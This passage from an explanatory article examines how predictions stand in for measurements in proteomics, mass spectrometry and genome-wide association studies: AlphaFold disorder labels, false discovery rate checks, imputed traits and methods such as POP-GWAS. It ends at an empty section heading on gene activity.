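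Predictions can also suffice without an experiment if the question doesn't depend on fine structural detail. Biologists who compare distantly related proteins look at differences of 2 to 3 Å, and Terwilliger and colleagues consider an error of about 1 Å unimportant for that purpose. The same error could ruin a study of how a drug contacts its target. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and confirming structural details by experiment, especially where the protein interacts with something that was not part of the prediction.

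Plausible geometry in a predicted structure does not remove the need for experiment. In the 102 test proteins, only 0.2% of AlphaFold's side chains had unusual shapes, compared with 1.5% in the deposited structures, yet the deposited structures fitted the experimental data far better. The predictions were also no more reliable for biologically important residues. Publications describing these proteins mention 733 residues by name, usually because they matter to how the protein works. AlphaFold's side chains were clearly incompatible with the experimental map for 53 of these (7%), the same rate as for all residues.

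## What happens when proteomics studies treat predictions as data?

Proteomics is the large-scale study of proteins, often all the proteins in a cell or an organism. Its researchers use predictions as data in two ways. Some convert AlphaFold's structures into labels for hundreds of thousands of residues and look for statistical patterns. Others identify the proteins in a sample by comparing readings from a mass spectrometer with those a neural network predicts.

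### From a structure to a disorder label

After a cell has made a protein, enzymes can attach chemical groups to some of its residues. Phosphorylation adds a phosphate group, acetylation adds an acetyl group, and ubiquitination adds a small protein called ubiquitin, which often marks the protein for destruction. Biologists have catalogued hundreds of thousands of modified residues but know the function of very few. A modification's location is one clue to its function. Phosphate groups, for example, tend to sit in *intrinsically disordered regions* (IDRs), stretches of protein with no single stable shape. Earlier structural studies of this pattern could use only proteins with measured structures, which cover stable parts better than disordered ones.

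Bludau, Willems and colleagues (2022), in *The structural context of posttranslational modifications at a proteome-wide scale*, extended the question to 20,053 human proteins and 334,529 modification sites. AlphaFold does not output disorder. It gives every residue a position, even in regions that never settle into one, so the team had to derive a label from each predicted structure:

1. For each residue, measure the distance to every other residue and add AlphaFold's predicted aligned error for that pair.
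2. Count the residues that are still within 24 Å. Neighbors whose position is uncertain drop out.
3. Average the counts along the chain to smooth them.
4. Label the residue disordered if the average is 34.27 or less.

The team chose this cutoff using 3,062 proteins with regions that other researchers had classified as ordered or disordered. At this cutoff, the method finds about 85% of the disordered residues and mislabels 5% of the structured ones. Without using the predicted error, it would find only 79%.

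Bludau and colleagues summarized each comparison with an *odds ratio*. If a share p of residues is disordered, the odds of disorder are p/(1 − p). The odds ratio divides the odds for modified residues (p₁) by the odds for the comparison group (p₀):

odds ratio = [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₀/(1 − p₀)]

An odds ratio of 1 means no association, and a value above 1 means that modified residues are disordered more often. Most modifications, including phosphorylation, had odds ratios above 1, but acetylation had a ratio of 0.9 and ubiquitination 0.6. The team suspected that many ubiquitin tags mark misfolded proteins, because most of the ubiquitin data came from cells treated with a drug that stops the destruction of tagged proteins. An experiment with treated and untreated cells supported this. The odds ratio was 0.4 for sites that appeared only in treated cells and 1.4 for sites that appeared only in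 untreated ones.

All these figures come from naive substitution, since the calculation treats each disorder label as a measurement.

### The same question with measured labels

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested prediction-powered inference (PPI) on part of these data, 10,803 residues with both a measured disorder label and a prediction. As in their galaxy test, they ran 100 trials, each using the labels of a different random sample. In each trial, they calculated a 97.5% PPI interval for p₁ and another for p₀. Pairing the lowest p₁ with the highest p₀ gives the lower end of an interval for the odds ratio, and the opposite pairing gives the upper end. Each PPI interval excludes the true value at most 2.5% of the time, so the odds-ratio interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time.

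The naive interval for phosphorylation was far too narrow and clearly too high. PPI needed 316 measured labels to show that the odds ratio exceeds 1, while the classical method, which ignores predictions, needed 799.

That saving depends on having many predictions. When the researchers limited the unmeasured sample to 1,000 residues, PPI needed 869 labels and the classical method needed 652. The classical figure should have stayed at 799, because the size of the unmeasured sample does not affect that method. These label counts are therefore imprecise, perhaps by as much as a fifth.

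*Proteomics with AlphaFold*, a tutorial on Stephen Salerno's website, gives actual estimates for what appear to be the same data with one fewer residue. The table shows one random split with 500 measured labels.

| Method | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,802 measured labels | 2.13 | 1.92 to 2.37 |
| Naive substitution | 2.72 | 2.41 to 3.07 |
| 500 measured labels only | 2.07 | 1.29 to 3.37 |
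| PPI | 2.27 | 1.64 to 3.15 |
| Chen and Chen's estimator | 2.21 | 1.68 to 2.92 |

The tutorial's totals imply that about 22.3% of the phosphorylated residues and 11.9% of the others are disordered, which gives the odds ratio of 2.13. Treating predictions as measurements gets the direction of the effect right but exaggerates its size. This is good enough for a biologist who only wants to know whether phosphorylation is more common in disordered regions, but it could mislead one who wants to know how much more common it is, or to rank several modifications.

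The size also depends on an arbitrary cutoff. The predictions are probabilities, and the naive analysis in the table counts a residue as disordered if its probability is above 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.2 the odds ratio is 2.24, and with 0.8 it is 2.91. The interval for the 0.2 cutoff contains the true value, but nobody could know that 0.2 was the better choice without measured labels.

The direction of an association is less certain when the odds ratio is close to 1. The naive estimate here was 28% too high. An error of that size, in either direction, would leave the ubiquitination ratio of 0.6 below 1, but it could move the acetylation ratio of 0.9 above 1. The acetylation result's p-value of 6 × 10⁻⁸ does not rule out such a bias.

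### Why the naive estimate was too high

Labeling errors that are equally common among phosphorylated and unphosphorylated residues pull an odds ratio toward 1. Suppose the labels are correct for 85% of disordered residues and wrong for 5% of structured ones in both groups. If the true ratio were 2.13, the estimate would be 1.74. An estimate above the true ratio means the error rates differ between the groups. For example, if the labels were wrong for 8% of structured residues in the phosphorylated group and 2% in the other, the estimate would be 2.50, although the overall error rate for structured residues would still be about 5%.

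The likely cause is the way Angelopoulos and colleagues predicted disorder. They calculated how much of each residue's surface is exposed to water in the AlphaFold structure, averaged this along the chain, and converted it into a probability of disorder. Bludau and colleagues used neighbor counts instead, and found that even within structured regions, phosphorylation tends to occur on exposed residues and ubiquitination on buried ones. A predictor that equates exposure with disorder will therefore probably mislabel more of the phosphorylated residues.

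In the tutorial's data, 3,738 of the 4,785 residues without a phosphate group (78%) carry ubiquitin, so the odds ratio of 2.13 mostly compares phosphorylated residues with ubiquitinated ones. Bludau and colleagues instead compared phosphorylated residues with all residues of the three types that can carry a phosphate group. The re-analysis is good evidence that naive substitution can distort an odds ratio of this kind, but we can't use it to estimate how far off the published ratios are.

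### Where the measured labels come from

Bludau and colleagues took their reference labels from Akdel, Pires and colleagues' *A structural biology community assessment of AlphaFold2 applications* (2022). Akdel and colleagues had taken the labels from the test data for IUPred2, a program that predicts disorder from a protein's sequence. In the supplement to *IUPred2A*, Mészáros, Erdős and Dosztányi list two pairs of test sets. In the newer pair, the disordered examples come from DisProt, a database that curators compile by hand from published experiments, and the structured examples are "ordered monomers". Akdel and colleagues do not specify which pair they used.

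AlphaFold probably trained on many of the structured examples, because the usual evidence that a protein is ordered is a structure in the Protein Data Bank (PDB). Akdel and colleagues point out that researchers often define disorder as whatever X-ray crystallography fails to resolve, and that AlphaFold learned mainly from X-ray structures. The link between low confidence and disorder could therefore result partly from how disorder is defined.

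This overlap does not invalidate the re-analysis, because Angelopoulos and colleagues split the residues at random, so it affects the measured and unmeasured samples equally. But the same correction might not work for the whole proteome, because AlphaFold may make larger or different errors on proteins without a measured structure.

The labeled residues are also unrepresentative. About 18% are disordered, whereas a sequence-based program predicts that 32.8% of all human residues are. Disorder comes in stretches, so neighboring residues usually share a label. Ten thousand residues from a limited number of proteins therefore contain much less information about proteins in general than ten thousand independent observations would.

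One of Bludau and colleagues' main findings falls largely outside the reference data. They identified 2,454 proteins with a "short IDR", a disordered stretch of at most 20 residues between two large structured regions, and found that phosphorylation sites with a known regulatory role were especially common there (odds ratio 1.57). Some short IDRs are only two residues long. According to *Critical Assessment of Protein Intrinsic Disorder Round 3*, DisProt includes only segments of at least 10 residues and leaves out short loops between structural elements, so the 85% detection rate may not apply to short IDRs. The finding has some independent support, because 72 of the short IDRs overlap with known activation loops, parts of signaling enzymes that often move when they gain a phosphate group.

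### Disordered regions that AlphaFold folds

Some proteins have no stable shape on their own but fold when they bind a partner or gain a modification. In *Systematic identification of conditionally folded intrinsically disordered regions by AlphaFold2*, Alderson, Pritišanac and colleagues (2023) call this *conditional folding*. They looked up AlphaFold's confidence scores (pLDDT) for the roughly 3.5 million human residues that a sequence-based program classifies as disordered. About 500,000 of them (14.3%) scored at least 70, the usual threshold for a confident structure. The share was nearly 30% for human regions in DisProt, where experiments support the disorder.

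AlphaFold's structures for these regions often resemble the folded state. Alderson and colleagues examined three proteins that other researchers had studied with nuclear magnetic resonance, which can observe proteins in solution. In isolation, none of the three had the stable structure that AlphaFold confidently predicted. One of them, 4E-BP2, folds into four strands when it carries several phosphate groups, and AlphaFold reproduced those strands to within 0.35 Å. But the predicted structure also had helices that resemble a different state, which doesn't coexist with the first and occurs when 4E-BP2 has no phosphate groups and is bound to another protein.

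No single disorder label is correct for a protein like 4E-BP2, which is disordered without its phosphate groups and partly folded with them. Labeling disorder by low pLDDT would count its phosphorylation sites as structured and miss a real case of phosphorylation in a disordered region. If such cases are common, they lower the odds ratio. The estimate in the re-analysis was too high, so errors in the other direction must have outweighed them there.

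Disorder labels based on exposure can also disagree with those based on confidence. Ataxin-8 consists of one methionine followed by 79 glutamines. Alderson and colleagues' sequence-based program classifies all of it as disordered, but AlphaFold predicts a single long helix with a pLDDT above 90. A helix rises about 1.5 Å per residue, so a residue in the middle of an isolated helix has about 32 others within 24 Å. That is just below Bludau and colleagues' cutoff of 34.27, so their method would label it disordered. *Intrinsic protein disorder and conditional folding in AlphaFoldDB* describes other exposed regions with fairly high confidence and suggests that they may bind partners. A pLDDT cutoff of 70 also doesn't cleanly separate disordered regions that fold conditionally from those that don't, since *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* reports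 signs of conditional folding at scores between 50 and 70 as well.

AlphaFold may not be the best source for these labels. Akdel and colleagues found that it outperformed IUPred2 but noted that other programs do too. Zhao, Ghadermarzi and Kurgan (2023) compared it with 20 disorder predictors in *Comparative evaluation of AlphaFold2 and disorder predictors for prediction of intrinsic disorder*. AlphaFold reached an AUC of 0.77, while several specialized programs reached about 0.8 and typically took 20 seconds, compared with AlphaFold's 20 minutes. AlphaFold's estimates of the share of a protein that is disordered were off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 15 for the best specialized program.

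### Matching spectra to predicted spectra

The modification sites in Bludau and colleagues' study are inferences too. Researchers find such sites mainly by mass spectrometry. An enzyme cuts a sample's proteins into short chains called peptides. A mass spectrometer weighs the peptides, breaks them up and weighs the fragments. The resulting *spectrum* records each fragment's mass and signal strength. A search program then looks for the peptide whose expected spectrum fits best, and a modification shows up as extra mass on some fragments.

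Simple addition gives the expected masses from the peptide's sequence, but not the signal strengths. Researchers traditionally took signal strengths from *spectral libraries*, collections of measured spectra from already identified peptides. Neural networks such as Prosit can now predict the spectrum of almost any peptide, so a library can include peptides that no one has measured. Libraries are particularly useful in *data-independent acquisition* (DIA), in which the instrument breaks up many peptides at once and the program has to separate their mixed signals.

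The prediction is only a template, and a real spectrum still has to match it. If the network predicts a peptide's spectrum badly, the program will usually just miss that peptide. False identifications are a bigger concern, because a larger library gives each spectrum more wrong peptides to match by chance.

### Decoys

Search programs limit false identifications by controlling the *false discovery rate* (FDR), the expected share of accepted matches that are wrong. The usual limit is 1%. To estimate the FDR, the program adds *decoys* to the real sequences it searches. Decoys are fake sequences, typically made by reversing or shuffling real ones. If there are as many decoys as real sequences, an incorrectly identified spectrum should be equally likely to match either. Suppose 10,000 matches to real sequences and 100 matches to decoys score above some cutoff. Then about 100 of the 10,000 are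 probably wrong, and the estimated FDR is 1%. If the estimate is too high, the program raises the cutoff.

This reasoning fails if wrong matches are more likely to land on real sequences than on decoys. If 60% land on real sequences and 40% on decoys, 100 decoy matches imply 150 wrong matches among the 10,000, and the true rate is 1.5%. Predicted libraries could cause this imbalance, because the network learned from real peptides and may produce less realistic spectra for decoys. A program that adjusts its scoring to separate real sequences from decoys could also cause it.

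An ordinary search would not reveal the imbalance. Feng, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *Using the entrapment sequence method as a standard to evaluate key steps* that decoys let researchers estimate the error rate but do not directly show which matches to real sequences are false.

### Testing the decoys

An *entrapment* test exposes some of these errors. The tester adds sequences from species that are not in the sample, and the program treats them as ordinary candidates. In *ProjDIA*, which introduces a new search program, the sample was a human cell line and the added sequences came from yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*. The tester has to exclude the few yeast and bacterial peptides that also occur in humans. Any others the program accepts must be mistakes.

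Let T be the number of accepted human peptides, E the number of accepted foreign ones, and r the number of foreign sequences divided by the number of human ones. If wrong matches land on any sequence with equal probability, the E visible mistakes imply another E/r hidden among the human peptides. The estimated share of false matches is then

E × (1 + 1/r) / (T + E)

Suppose there are as many foreign sequences as human ones, so r is 1, and a program with a stated FDR of 1% accepts 9,920 human and 80 foreign peptides. The 80 foreign peptides are mistakes, and there are probably 80 more mistakes among the human peptides, so the estimated error rate is 1.6%. Counting only the foreign peptides would give 0.8%, which looks acceptable because it is below the stated 1%.

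The simple share, E/(T + E), is only a lower bound on the error. If it exceeds 1%, the program has failed, but the true error can still exceed 1% when the share is below that. *Fusion Entrapment Enables Unbiased Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control* reports that earlier studies often relied on lower bounds of this kind. In *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025) identified three common ways of validating a program's error control. One was invalid, one gave only a lower bound, and one was valid but had little statistical power. They concluded that the field has limited insight into how well its programs control errors, especially for DIA.

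Wen and colleagues set out a formal theory of entrapment and tested current programs with more rigorous estimates. According to the fusion entrapment paper's summary of their results, many leading programs did not accurately keep to their stated false discovery rate (FDR). The true rate in a study that reports a "1% FDR" may therefore differ from 1%.

Entrapment makes its own assumption, that foreign sequences are as likely as human ones to attract wrong matches. One of Wen and colleagues' estimates makes this more plausible by using a *paired* design, in which every real peptide gets its own entrapment counterpart. The fusion entrapment paper addresses *cascaded* searches, where the usual design fails. In these searches, a program searches one database first and passes only the unmatched spectra on to the next.

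### What a built-in check can and cannot catch

Bludau and colleagues could not have detected a biased odds ratio from their proteome-wide results. They had an accuracy figure from reference proteins, but no estimate of how labeling errors affected each comparison. Mass spectrometrists have an error check in every search, and other researchers can test that check and have found that it is often inadequate. A similar check for disorder was possible in 2022, at least for well-studied proteins, because the reference labels that the team used to choose a cutoff could also have supplied a rectifier to correct for labeling errors.

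But even an accurate FDR would not guarantee a sound statistical analysis. It covers only false identifications, not the peptides a program misses. It is also an average over all accepted matches, so it can be low even when mistakes are concentrated in one type of modification.

The error rate also rises when researchers combine studies. Suppose ten laboratories each report 10,000 modification sites, of which 100 are wrong. In the extreme case, all ten report the same 9,900 real sites, but their false sites are all different. The combined list then has 9,900 real sites and 1,000 false ones, so about 9% of it is wrong, although only 1% of each laboratory's list was. Bludau and colleagues took their modification sites from a database that draws on more than 677 publications for ubiquitination alone.

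## Can a predicted trait replace a measured one in genetic studies?

Like mass spectrometrists, geneticists search a very large number of candidates and use a strict cutoff to limit false positives. The cutoff limits false positives that arise by chance, but not those that arise because a predicted trait's errors have genetic causes of their own.

A *genome-wide association study* (GWAS) tests genetic variants across the genome, often millions, for association with a trait such as height or diabetes. Most of these variants are single-letter differences in DNA, and each person has zero, one or two copies of the rarer letter. For each variant, researchers estimate how much the trait changes with each copy. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, a million tests of variants with no effect would give about 50,000 false positives. Geneticists therefore require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which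 is 0.05 divided by a million. Neighboring variants tend to pass together from parent to child, so a real effect usually appears as a cluster of significant variants, which geneticists count as one *locus*.

Most genetic variants have tiny effects on a trait, and a genome-wide association study (GWAS) may need hundreds of thousands of participants to detect them. *Biobanks*, which are large collections of genetic and health data, have enough genotypes. UK Biobank, for example, has them for about half a million people. But biobanks often lack measurements of traits that require a scan or a special laboratory test. Miao, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Valid inference for machine learning-assisted GWAS* that in November 2023, brain scans, heart scans, protein measurements and three other kinds of data were each missing for between 45% and 94% of UK Biobank participants.

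### Predicted genotypes

The genotypes are partly predictions too, because a genotyping chip measures only some of the variants. *Aggregating single nucleotide polymorphisms improves filtering for false-positive associations postimputation* (Stahl, Papiol and colleagues, 2025) simulated studies with three commercial chips, which measured between 2% and 14% of the 638,810 variants in the data for chromosome 19.

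*Genotype imputation* fills in the variants that a genotyping chip did not read. A program compares the variants the chip did read with a reference panel of fully sequenced people, finds matching stretches of DNA and infers the variants in between. For each missing variant, it gives the probabilities that a person has zero, one or two copies. Researchers often analyze the *dosage*, the expected number of copies. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the dosage is 0.6 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.2.

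Each imputed variant also gets a quality score, often called INFO, which compares the statistical information in the imputed genotypes with what measured ones would contain. The score is near 1 when everyone's imputed genotype is nearly certain, and near 0 when the imputation is little better than a guess based on how common the variant is. Researchers commonly discard variants that score below a cutoff of 0.3 or 0.8.

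Geneticists largely accept inferred genotypes in place of measured ones, for good statistical reasons. The genotype is the explanatory variable in a GWAS, and a well-calibrated dosage has mainly Berkson error, which leaves the slope unbiased. The program also infers genotypes from neighboring DNA, without using the trait, so its errors are usually unrelated to the trait.

The errors can still produce false associations. In *An empirical evaluation of imputation accuracy for association statistics*, Almeida, Oliveira and colleagues (2011) compared imputed and directly genotyped versions of 387,662 variants in a diabetes study. At a threshold of 10⁻⁵, 73 imputed variants were significant, but only 38 of those were also significant when genotyped. Nine of the ten strongest imputed associations were false. The strongest had a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ when imputed and 0.24 when genotyped. In all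 nine cases, the variant's two possible DNA letters were almost equally common, and the program had probably swapped them.

Imputation programs have improved since then, but researchers still can't use a quality score to separate true associations from false ones. In Stahl and colleagues' simulations, 60% of the significant variants with scores between 0.3 and 0.8 were true associations when the researchers analyzed dosages. A cutoff of 0.8 would discard these true associations, and a cutoff of 0.3 would keep the 40% that were false. Judging clusters of neighboring variants worked better than judging each variant alone.

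Rare variants are especially difficult to impute because few people in the reference panel carry them. The program may miss carriers in the study, and the quality score may not reveal this. A similar problem affects populations that reference panels cover poorly, because the panels may lack stretches of DNA common in those populations. A researcher who doubts an important imputed variant can still genotype it directly in the same DNA samples.

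### Predicted traits

Researchers now fill in missing traits as well. In *Deep learning-based phenotype imputation on population-scale biobank data increases genetic discoveries* (2023), An, Pazokitoroudi and colleagues trained a neural network called AutoComplete on data from about 300,000 UK Biobank participants. One version used 230 traits related to the heart and metabolism, including blood tests, body measurements, medication and diet. Another used 372 traits related to psychiatric disorders, including symptoms, family history and demographic information.

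An and colleagues trained the network to reconstruct values they had hidden. Missing values in a biobank come in groups, because someone who skipped a questionnaire lacks all its answers. They therefore hid the same combinations of values that were missing for other participants. When they tested the network by hiding values at random instead, its average accuracy looked about 40% higher than in the more realistic test.

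They then ran GWAS on three traits, first with only the measured values and then with predictions filling in the missing ones. Direct bilirubin is a breakdown product of hemoglobin that laboratories measure in blood.

| Trait | Share missing | Squared correlation of prediction and truth | Loci, measured values only | Loci after filling the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct bilirubin | 21% | 0.51 | 42 | 43 |
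| Lifetime depression | 80% | 0.51 | 1 | 29 |
| Cannabis use | 67% | 0.31 | 1 | 29 |

To check the gains, An and colleagues ran another GWAS on only the people with predicted values and found 51 loci. In the people with measured values, 38 of the 51 had a p-value below 0.05, all with effects in the same direction. Outside studies had data on 43 of the loci, of which 26 had a p-value below 0.05, 25 of them with effects in the same direction. The *genetic correlation* between the predicted and measured traits, which compares variants' effects across the whole genome, was close to 1.

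This is good evidence for most of the loci, but 13 of the 51 showed no clear effect on the measured trait. Some of these probably have real effects that the measured sample was too small to detect, and others may be false positives. An and colleagues also repeated the imputation ten times so that their intervals would better reflect its uncertainty, but this cannot remove a bias that all ten versions share.

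### How a variant gets linked to the wrong trait

A model predicts one trait from others, and those other traits have genetic causes of their own. In the simplest case, the prediction is a weighted sum:

predicted trait = a₁ × (input 1) + a₂ × (input 2) + …

A variant's effect on the predicted trait is then the same weighted sum of its effects on the inputs:

effect on predicted trait = a₁ × (effect on input 1) + a₂ × (effect on input 2) + …

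A variant that affects an input will therefore usually affect the predicted trait, even if it has no effect on the real one.

Miao and colleagues found such variants when they predicted type 2 diabetes. The strongest predictor in their model was HbA1c, the share of a person's hemoglobin with sugar attached, which doctors use to diagnose the disease. Hemoglobin collects sugar for as long as its red blood cell lives, so a variant that makes red cells live longer can raise HbA1c without raising blood sugar. The higher HbA1c raises the predicted risk of diabetes, so a GWAS of that prediction links the variant to diabetes.

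Even a small effect of this kind can easily pass the strict significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which requires an estimate about 5.5 standard errors from zero. Suppose each copy of a common variant raises the predicted risk by 0.03 standard deviations. In a GWAS of 300,000 people, the standard error would be about 0.003, so the estimate would be about ten standard errors from zero.

To see how common the problem is, Miao and colleagues used 408,325 UK Biobank participants with known diagnoses, 18,147 of whom had diabetes. They trained a model on a quarter of the participants, hid the diagnoses of the rest, and used the model to predict them. The predictions had a correlation of 0.6 with the real diagnoses, similar to that in published studies. A GWAS of the predictions found 135 loci, but only 25 of these were also significant in a GWAS of all participants' real diagnoses. The team then looked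 up the loci in the largest diabetes GWAS of the time, which had 74,124 cases, and tried more lenient thresholds.

| p-value required to count as replicated | Loci that failed with UK Biobank diagnoses | Loci that failed in the largest diabetes GWAS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 81% | 48% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 69% | 39% |
| 0.05 | 17% | 16% |

The 81% figure probably overstates the share of false associations, because a study with 18,147 cases will miss many weak but real effects. The true share is more likely between one in six (the lenient result) and one in two (the strict result in the larger study). Either would be far too high for a method that is meant to make even one false positive unlikely.

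Miao and colleagues examined four of the false associations more closely and found that all four variants substantially affected red blood cells but had no effect on blood sugar or insulin. Yet the genetic correlation between predicted and real diabetes was 0.99. A genetic correlation can be this high even if a few dozen variants affect only the prediction, as long as thousands of others affect both traits similarly. An and colleagues' genetic correlations therefore can't rule out that some of their new loci affect only the prediction.

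The risk is smaller when the model's input is a picture of the trait itself. *Large-scale machine learning-based phenotyping significantly improves genomic discovery* (2020) describes a model that uses photographs of the eye to measure the size of the optic nerve head's central "cup" relative to the whole disc, a ratio doctors use to assess glaucoma. Experts grade the same photographs, so a genetic variant has few ways to change the prediction without changing the optic nerve. The GWAS found 156 loci, including 62 of the 65 from an earlier study of 67,040 hand-graded photographs.

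Recovering known loci shows that real genetic signals remain detectable with a predicted trait, but it doesn't show whether newly found loci are real. The same limitation applies to MILTON, a system described in the review *From Foundations to Frontiers* (McGrath and Benton, 2026). MILTON uses blood markers and similar measurements to find probable undiagnosed patients among a study's controls. After adding these people to the cases, researchers recovered known links between genes and diseases and found 182 new ones. Some of the new links could involve genes that affect only these measurements, not the disease.

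### A GWAS of a genetic risk score

In one study of Alzheimer's disease, the predicted trait came entirely from genetic data. A *polygenic risk score* adds up the risk variants a person carries, weighting each by its estimated effect in an earlier GWAS. Gouveia, Gibbons and colleagues (2022), in *Genome-wide association of polygenic risk extremes for Alzheimer's disease in the UK Biobank*, calculated this score for 377,834 people, using variants with a p-value below 0.05 in the earlier GWAS. They then ran a new GWAS comparing the 18,892 people with the highest scores to the 18,892 with the lowest.

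This GWAS of 37,784 people found 246 loci. The largest GWAS of Alzheimer's disease itself had found 38 in 1,126,563 people.

Gouveia and colleagues reasoned that people who carry many known risk variants would also carry more of the unknown ones. They cautioned that their associations were with the genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease and not necessarily with the disease itself. Only 365 of the 18,892 people with the highest genetic risk scores had a diagnosis.

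Uffelmann, Posthuma and Peyrot (2023), in *Genome-wide association studies of polygenic risk score-derived phenotypes*, objected that the study had tested variants for association with a score made from those same variants. About 5% of variants with no effect on a disease will have a p-value below 0.05 by chance, and these enter the score along with the real ones. Each gets a small weight in the score, so people with more copies of it automatically have higher (or lower) scores. With enough participants, a second GWAS will detect this association with the score, even though the variant has no effect on the disease.

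Uffelmann and colleagues tested this with 170,000 simulated variants, of which 1,200 affected the disease. They ran a first GWAS, built a score from it and compared people with extreme scores in a second GWAS. At a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, the 168,800 variants without an effect should produce about one false positive per 120 studies. The second GWAS produced an average of 402 false positives when the two GWASs used different people, and 659 when everyone in the second had also taken part in the first. All the excess false positives came from variants in the score. Gouveia and colleagues' data also overlapped, because UK Biobank participants had contributed to the earlier GWAS.

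The simulations also contradict the reasoning behind the design. Real risk variants outside the score were harder to detect in the second GWAS than in the first, partly because the design discards 90% of the participants. Another reason is that variants on different chromosomes pass to children independently, so the known risk variants a person carries give almost no information about the unknown ones.

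Gouveia and colleagues showed that some of their 246 loci are real. Several, including *IL34* and *KANSL1*, had missed significance in the earlier GWAS, but independent studies later linked them to Alzheimer's disease. However, the score would inevitably include real risk variants that had narrowly missed significance, and the second GWAS can't separate these from variants included by chance. The number of false loci is therefore unknown. The simulated counts exceed 246 and can't be applied directly to the real data, partly because the simulation used independent variants, whereas real neighboring variants are correlated.

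Researchers could avoid the circularity by building the score from 21 chromosomes, testing variants on the remaining one, and repeating this for each chromosome. According to Uffelmann and colleagues, this would probably remove most of the false positives. It would also remove the apparent gain in power, which existed only for variants in the score.

Another common substitute for a diagnosis in Alzheimer's research is asking participants whether their parents had the disease. McGrath and Benton summarize work by Wu and colleagues, who found that many loci from such studies are inconsistent with those from studies of patients' own diagnoses. The substitution also created false genetic correlations with education and cognitive ability. None of the corrections that Wu and colleagues tried fully removed these biases.

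### Correcting each variant separately

Miao and colleagues' remedy, POP-GWAS, requires predictions for everyone, including the people who have measured values. For each variant, it combines three estimated effects:

corrected effect = (effect on measured trait, measured sample) + w × (effect on predicted trait, unmeasured sample − effect on predicted trait, measured sample)

The weight is

w = r × N/(N + n)

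where n and N are the sizes of the measured and unmeasured samples, and r is the correlation between the measured and predicted traits after adjusting for variables such as age and sex. With both traits on the same scale, this is tuned prediction-powered inference (PPI) applied to one variant at a time.

In the diabetes test, r was about 0.6 and the unmeasured sample made up three quarters of the total, so w was about 0.45. Suppose a red-cell variant has an effect of 0.030 on predicted diabetes in the unmeasured sample, 0.031 in the measured sample, and 0.001 on real diabetes. The corrected effect is 0.001 + 0.45 × (0.030 − 0.031), or about 0.0006. The subtraction removes the false effect because it is present in both samples.

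Earlier studies did not do this subtraction. Some analyzed only the predictions, some pooled them with measured values, and some used predictions for everyone. Miao and colleagues show that all these designs estimate a weighted sum of the effects on the measured and predicted traits. The weights are never negative, so pooling can dilute a false effect but cannot remove it.

With POP-GWAS, none of the red-cell variants was significant. The method found 13 loci, compared with 6 from the measured quarter of the participants alone. All 13 were significant in the GWAS of real diagnoses, but that GWAS included the same people, so it was not an independent test. Naive substitution had found 25 confirmed loci, but also 110 unconfirmed ones. The longer list might still suit a laboratory that can test all 135.

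Miao and colleagues also applied POP-GWAS to bone density at 14 sites in the skeleton. They had X-ray scans of 40,403 people and predictions for another 367,749, based partly on body weight and an ultrasound measurement of the heel. The number of loci rose from 135 to 188. At four sites with earlier scan-based studies, 87% to 100% of the loci had a p-value below 0.05 and an effect in the same direction in those studies. The corrected density of the upper thigh bone had a stronger genetic correlation with hip fracture (−0.71) than the heel measurement did (−0.51), so the results didn't simply reproduce the genetics of the heel measurement.

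The gain in precision was modest. Depending on the site, the 367,749 predictions were worth between about 3,900 and 20,400 additional scans. Geneticists had often estimated the effective sample size as n + r²N, which grows without limit as predictions accumulate. Miao and colleagues point out that this formula assumes that every variant's effects on the predicted and measured traits are proportional. Without that assumption, the limit is the one for tuned PPI:

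effective sample size = n / (1 − r² × N/(N + n))

For lifetime depression, An and colleagues reported an effective sample size of 193,379, up from 67,164 measured values. With their squared correlation of 0.51 and 80% of values missing, the formula gives only about 113,000.

### Using the prediction as a second trait

Another approach is to analyze the measured trait and a stand-in for it together, as two correlated traits. McCaw, Gaynor and Sun (2023), in *Leveraging a Surrogate Outcome to Improve Inference on a Partially Missing Target Outcome*, developed a method for a target trait measured in only some people and a *surrogate* that correlates with it. A machine-learning prediction can serve as the surrogate. The method estimates each variant's effects on the target and the surrogate separately, so a variant that affects only red cells can affect predicted diabetes without affecting diabetes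 itself. Data from people with both values are used to estimate how strongly the two traits correlate after accounting for the variant's effects, and this correlation makes the surrogate useful for estimating the effect on the target.

In simulations and in data on gene activity in human tissues, McCaw and colleagues found that the joint analysis gave more precise estimates and more power than analyzing the target alone. If everyone has the surrogate and both traits follow bell curves on the same scale, the joint analysis gives approximately the same estimate as POP-GWAS, so in large samples the two methods should gain about the same amount from a given prediction. POP-GWAS has the practical advantage of needing only the summary results of each GWAS, which researchers can share more easily than individual records.

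Later work has extended these corrections to other analyses. *POP-TOOLS* (2024), the software for POP-GWAS, gained a version for rare variants in November 2024. *Task-agnostic machine-learning-assisted inference* introduces PSPS, which adds a correction to almost any established analysis, so researchers don't have to derive a new formula for each one.

The measured sample must be typical of everyone else, but in biobanks it often isn't. Gronsbell and colleagues assume that chance alone determines who has a measured value. In health records, however, a patient usually has a test result because a doctor had a reason to order the test. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn that when results are not missing at random, a GWAS of biomarkers can be biased. If doctors mostly order HbA1c tests for patients they suspect of having diabetes, a correction based on those patients may be wrong for everyone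 else.

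## Can predicted gene activity replace measured gene activity?

A GWAS can link a stretch of DNA to a disease without showing which gene is involved. Many of the variants it finds lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes and probably act by making a nearby gene more or less active. To identify that gene, researchers need to know how active each gene is in the people they study. They rarely have those measurements, so they use predictions. Three of the fifty applications that Salerno and colleagues list analyze predicted gene activity.

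A cell uses a gene by copying its DNA into RNA, which usually serves as the template for a protein. *Gene expression* is the amount of RNA that a gene produces. Laboratories measure it by RNA sequencing, which involves reading millions of RNA fragments from a sample and counting how many came from each gene. Nearly all of a person's cells contain the same DNA, but expression differs between tissues and changes with age, illness and time of day. A study of schizophrenia therefore needs brain tissue, which surgeons seldom take from living people. GTEx, a public collection of tissue from deceased donors, covers about a thousand people, far fewer than a typical GWAS.

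### Prediction from a person's variants

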